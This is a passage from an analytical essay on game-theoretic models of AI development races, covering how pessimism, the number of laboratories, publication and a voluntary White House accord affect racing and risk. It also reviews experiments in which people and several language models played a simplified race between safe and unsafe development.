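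The fit also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff packs the same 75% risk into fewer months, so each month carries more risk and going faster avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals spend 50% on research would do better either to slow down almost completely or to race as fast as it can. This is a problem because the published forecasts that Gan cites for this period have medians from 9 to 18 months. Laboratories may still race in a short takeoff. If κ keeps its baseline value, they spend 95% of their compute on research in a 9- or 12-month takeoff, the most the model allows.

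### What shared pessimism does

Greater shared pessimism can slow these laboratories down or speed them up, depending on what they are pessimistic about. They can speed up if they learn that safety research is less productive than they thought, as an earlier section explained. But if they come to believe that every stage of takeoff is more dangerous than they had thought, and that safety research is as effective as ever, a month of delay becomes more valuable and they slow down.

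Suppose all three come to believe that the risk at full speed is 90% instead of 75%. Gan's formulas imply that they would cut their research share from 50% to about 11%. If they were right, the actual risk would be about 71%, slightly lower than in the baseline even though the technology is more dangerous. If the true risk at full speed were still 75%, the actual risk would be 53%. Overestimating the danger would therefore make them safer than accurate beliefs would, though not nearly as safe as a common rule would.

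### Why extra developers matter in each model

In Gan's model, each new laboratory adds its own compute to the industry's total. To isolate the effect on incentives, the main version assumes that total hazard at a given speed stays the same, so each of four laboratories is responsible for a quarter of it. Each laboratory then removes less of the danger by slowing down alone, and has more rivals to win the prize from. Speed therefore rises steeply with the number of laboratories. Two laboratories use 11% of their compute for research and face a 53% risk, three use 50% and face 75%, and four use 95% and face 81%.

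Under that assumption, adding a fourth laboratory oddly makes each of the other three less dangerous. Gan therefore tries an alternative in which every laboratory carries a fixed amount of danger, so slowing down removes the same amount however many rivals there are. The prize is most attractive when there are three laboratories, because with more than three, each one's expected share of the prize becomes small compared with the business it will keep whether or not it wins. An extra laboratory may thus lead the others to slow down, but it also adds danger of its own, and total risk still rises with each addition from one laboratory to five.

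In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fragmentation divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, each of which then spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. The model therefore fits a merger, in which the combined firm keeps both firms' resources, better than it fits the closure of a laboratory. Gan's model is closer to a closure, because removing a laboratory also removes its compute. Closing a laboratory but letting its rivals buy its chips would fall somewhere between the two.

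The models also differ in whether safety spending can respond to competition. Firms in the first model speed up by taking resources from safety. Laboratories in Gan's model take resources from customers instead and keep the safety share fixed, so extra rivals endanger the world by leaving less time for safety research.

Other models do not support a general rule that fewer developers are safer. In Polborn's model, two rivals can be worse than three, and in the 2013 model, extra teams sometimes lower the risk.

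### When one laboratory holds back

Both models also cover the case where a single developer slows down. In Gan's model, if one laboratory cuts its research to the share that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three laboratories. Most of the drop comes from the restrained laboratory's own share of the hazard, since the risk would still fall to about 61% if its rivals did not cut back at all.

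Rivals might not slow down when one laboratory does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to respond to a credible commitment with restraint of their own, but in Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize. The model multiplies a laboratory's whole payoff by the chance of survival, so a safer rival raises the expected payoff without changing the trade-off between speed and danger. The slowdown therefore affects rivals' choices only by changing their odds of winning. With three laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is more than three times the value a laboratory keeps without it, and by speeding up if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

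Gan concludes that laboratories would not keep a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule. At the agreed speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing laboratory requires. This conclusion is limited because each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't punish a rival that breaks its word. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can punish rivals, and some of their agreements last without an enforcer. Even with a binding rule, a laboratory that secretly went faster would improve its odds.

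### If every laboratory published its findings

Open publication would work better than a pledge in Gan's model. Suppose every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately and so works from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds of winning. The hazard externality also disappears. If one laboratory cuts its research, it delays everyone, itself included, by a third as much as a common rule would, and removes a third as much hazard. The ratio of hazard removed to delay is the same as under the common rule, so the laboratories choose the same slow pace.

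This is consistent with the finding that developers can be more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. In those models, developers learn how far ahead a rival is but cannot catch up, whereas publication in Gan's sense lets rivals catch up.

In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A laboratory that delayed publication would keep a head start until it published, and one that did some research in private would again have a reason to hurry. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who could also read the findings. Because Gan treats the danger as misalignment, the model also leaves out people who might use published methods to cause harm deliberately. Finally, a laboratory would have to give up its most valuable secrets before it could be sure that its rivals had done the same.

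### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding". It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

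Each company promises four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and a separate internal team checks that those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator forms the third layer, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes no penalties and does not cover speed.

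Gan therefore predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could lower the risk by getting laboratories to do more for safety, but the laboratories would offset part of that reduction by speeding up. Turning the four layers into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, would make them binding but still leave every laboratory free to choose its speed.

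This prediction follows almost directly from how the model works. Gan's laboratories decide only how much compute to use for research, so the model leaves out boards that refuse to release a dangerous system and audits that change what a company believes about the danger. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals might learn nothing from them. In that case, the audits wouldn't support pacing as evaluators can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

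The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A limit on speed would be harder to agree on than the accord. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even regular meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A common rule on research would go further, because competitors would be agreeing to develop their products more slowly.

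## Do people and language models play these games as the theory predicts?

In nearly all of these models, developers choose the best response to their rivals. In two studies from 2026, people and language models played a simplified AI race, people in one study and language models in the other. People took only slightly fewer risks when the danger was 90% than when it was 10%, although theory predicts a sharp change. The language models differed so much from each other that no single theory fits them.

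### Players who copy instead of calculating

Both studies build on *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three co-authors, which models a population of players who race in pairs. A player compares its earnings with another player's and, if the other earned Δ more, adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β measures how strongly earnings influence copying. At β = 0.1, the probability is 50% if both earned the same and 88% if the other earned 20 more. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

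In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe players get half the prize each. An unsafe player moves s times as fast, so it beats a safe rival and collects the whole prize in 1/s of the time, which the model counts as s prizes. It keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe players each get half as much, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets nothing. For a player equally likely to meet either type, safety pays better when 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

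p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Above this risk, copying leads the population to safety. But everyone would be better off if all were safe whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 78% and 33%, and at risks between them the population ends up unsafe and worse off than if everyone were safe. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player who wins.

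If these players calculated instead of copying, mutual safety would be an equilibrium at any risk above 67%, and mutual unsafe play would be one at any risk below 100%. Where both are equilibria, imitation favours the risk-dominant one, which small private doubts also select in global games. The mechanism is different, because players who copy only have to see what others earned and need no beliefs about the danger or about their rivals' beliefs.

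The imitation model assumes that players see average results from many races, including the disasters. No such record would exist for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so the model is a poor guide to that case. It seems more useful for ordinary accidents, which companies can survive and learn from.

Han and his co-authors also tried a version in which a disaster harms the safe rival too. This changes almost nothing in a short race, because a safe player that loses the race has earned little that a disaster could take away. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more, unsafe play becomes more common because playing safe no longer protects those earnings.

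The frequency of unsafe play also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the players on networks. Unsafe play was about as common on a regular grid as when everyone could meet everyone, but much rarer when a few players had many competitors and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

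### The experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

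In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers never faced a setback. One hundred points were worth £2, with a maximum bonus of £5.

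The table shows average earnings for players who choose the same action in every round, where p is the maximum risk.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), that is, when p is at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, that is, when p is at most about 0.921. Unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when p is below about 0.515, both are equilibria from there to about 0.921, and safe play is the only equilibrium above that.

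Both outcomes are possible at 60% and at 90%. At 60%, a player should play safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too, whereas at 90% it needs to be only 3% sure. One would therefore expect far more caution at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered that prediction in advance, and it failed. From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Their other registered prediction was that people who took more risk in a separate choice among six gambles before the race would be more likely to choose the unsafe option, but they were not.

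One possible reason is that the best strategies are not among the two fixed ones. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can be unsafe once and safe from then on. The player then wins by half a step, and in a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, their risk is only 10%. They can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from always being safe. If such strategies are allowed, always being safe is never an equilibrium.

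The theory still fits poorly when players can copy their rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that do this, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With strong selection, their evolutionary model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. The model comes close to what people did only when selection is weak and strategies often change at random. A model with that much noise can reproduce moderate rates of unsafe play without explaining much about them.

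### What people responded to

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. In a simple version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. Someone who would otherwise make an unsafe move half the time would make one about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and depended on including the player's first move in the analysis. After a player had been unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns don't show what caused each choice.

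Copying a rival's last move is also common in other repeated games. It spreads unsafe play, but it would also reward a developer that visibly slowed down, provided its rival responded in the next round rather than several years later.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models into the same two-player race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

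The table compares how often different players were unsafe at each maximum risk. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
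| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, and the two GPT models barely reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing the unsafe action almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. For players who stick to one action, these choices give the better joint outcome at every level of risk. But a model can coordinate unusually easily with its own copy, so this result is only weak evidence of how it would treat a different rival.

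GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to that of people, but people's choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done, which had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's choices. People also differed much more from each other than copies of any one model did. Grouping similar races together produced eleven patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

Only the two GPT models played races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, although the evolutionary model suggests it would. This is weak evidence, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

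A sentence describing the company's executive as cautious or as fond of risk changed the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results may therefore reflect the prompt more than any settled attitude to risk. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 17% of those about expected payoffs.

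### What this says about shared beliefs

Participants in the human experiment came close to having common knowledge of the risk, though they could still doubt whether the other player would act rationally. Each read the maximum risk in the instructions, had to pass a comprehension test, and learnt that the other player had the same instructions and information. Yet their shared knowledge that the risk was 90% rather than 60% made no visible difference to how often they acted unsafely.

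That is some evidence that agreeing about the danger isn't enough to produce restraint. It doesn't show whether common knowledge helps, because nobody played a version without it. Since the researchers didn't pay players to predict their rivals' moves, there is also no good measure of whether people raced because they expected their rivals to race or because they gave little thought to the risk.

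A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which is the biggest difference from an AI catastrophe. This should have made players more careful than real developers. Players could also avoid setbacks in a way that real developers could not. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and never faces a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, this player earns 16.6 points on average, while a player who is unsafe from the start earns 6.8.

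Other experiments include a shared loss, though without a race. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six copies of a language model 40 points each and ten rounds in which to pay 120 points into a common pool. If they fell short, there was a known probability that all of them would lose their remaining points. Paying is worthwhile for the group only if that probability is above 50%, yet four of the five models tested paid about the same at every risk above zero. Several correctly identified the choice with the higher average payoff but didn't change what they paid. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

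People are much worse at avoiding a shared danger when they don't know where it begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When everyone knew that the threshold was 150, 80% of groups succeeded. The success rate fell to 40% when they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160. In Polborn's model, a crude public test of where danger begins is enough to lower the risk considerably. These results suggest that a test might have to be quite precise before people respond, although players in this game avoided danger by paying money, not by giving up a lead.

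### A better experiment

With a small rule change, the human experiment could test shared catastrophe. A single draw would decide whether both players lose everything, with the probability of loss, p, based on the winner's record. An always safe player facing an always unsafe one would then expect 5.4(1 − p) points instead of 5.4, and mutual unsafe play would be an equilibrium at any risk below 100%. At a 90% risk, a player who starts safe and then copies the other would expect 1.7 points instead of 16.6, because starting safe would no longer protect them from the loss. Playing unsafe from the start would therefore give a higher expected score.

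An experiment to test common knowledge would have to change what players know about each other while keeping their beliefs about the danger the same. For example, two players could each choose one action for the whole race, with the maximum risk equally likely to be 10% or 60%. In one version, each player would have a separate 50% chance of privately learning the maximum risk. In the other, the experimenter would announce it to both.

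A player who doesn't know the risk should race whatever its rival does. With a shared loss and a risk of 60%, an informed player should play safe only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will too, but it can be at most 50% sure because the rival may be uninformed. Theory therefore predicts that even two informed players will race without an announcement, but could both play safe after one. Comparing informed pairs with and without an announcement would show how much the announcement itself matters.

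To study uncertainty about alignment, the researchers would need another version in which players receive imperfect private test results and can choose whether to share them. In every version, the researchers should pay players for accurately predicting what their rivals will do.

The low stakes are harder to fix, because a participant who lost the 100-point prize lost £2, and no experiment can threaten people with a real catastrophe. Researchers could raise the prize to a month's pay to see whether behaviour changes, or recruit people who make safety decisions at AI companies.
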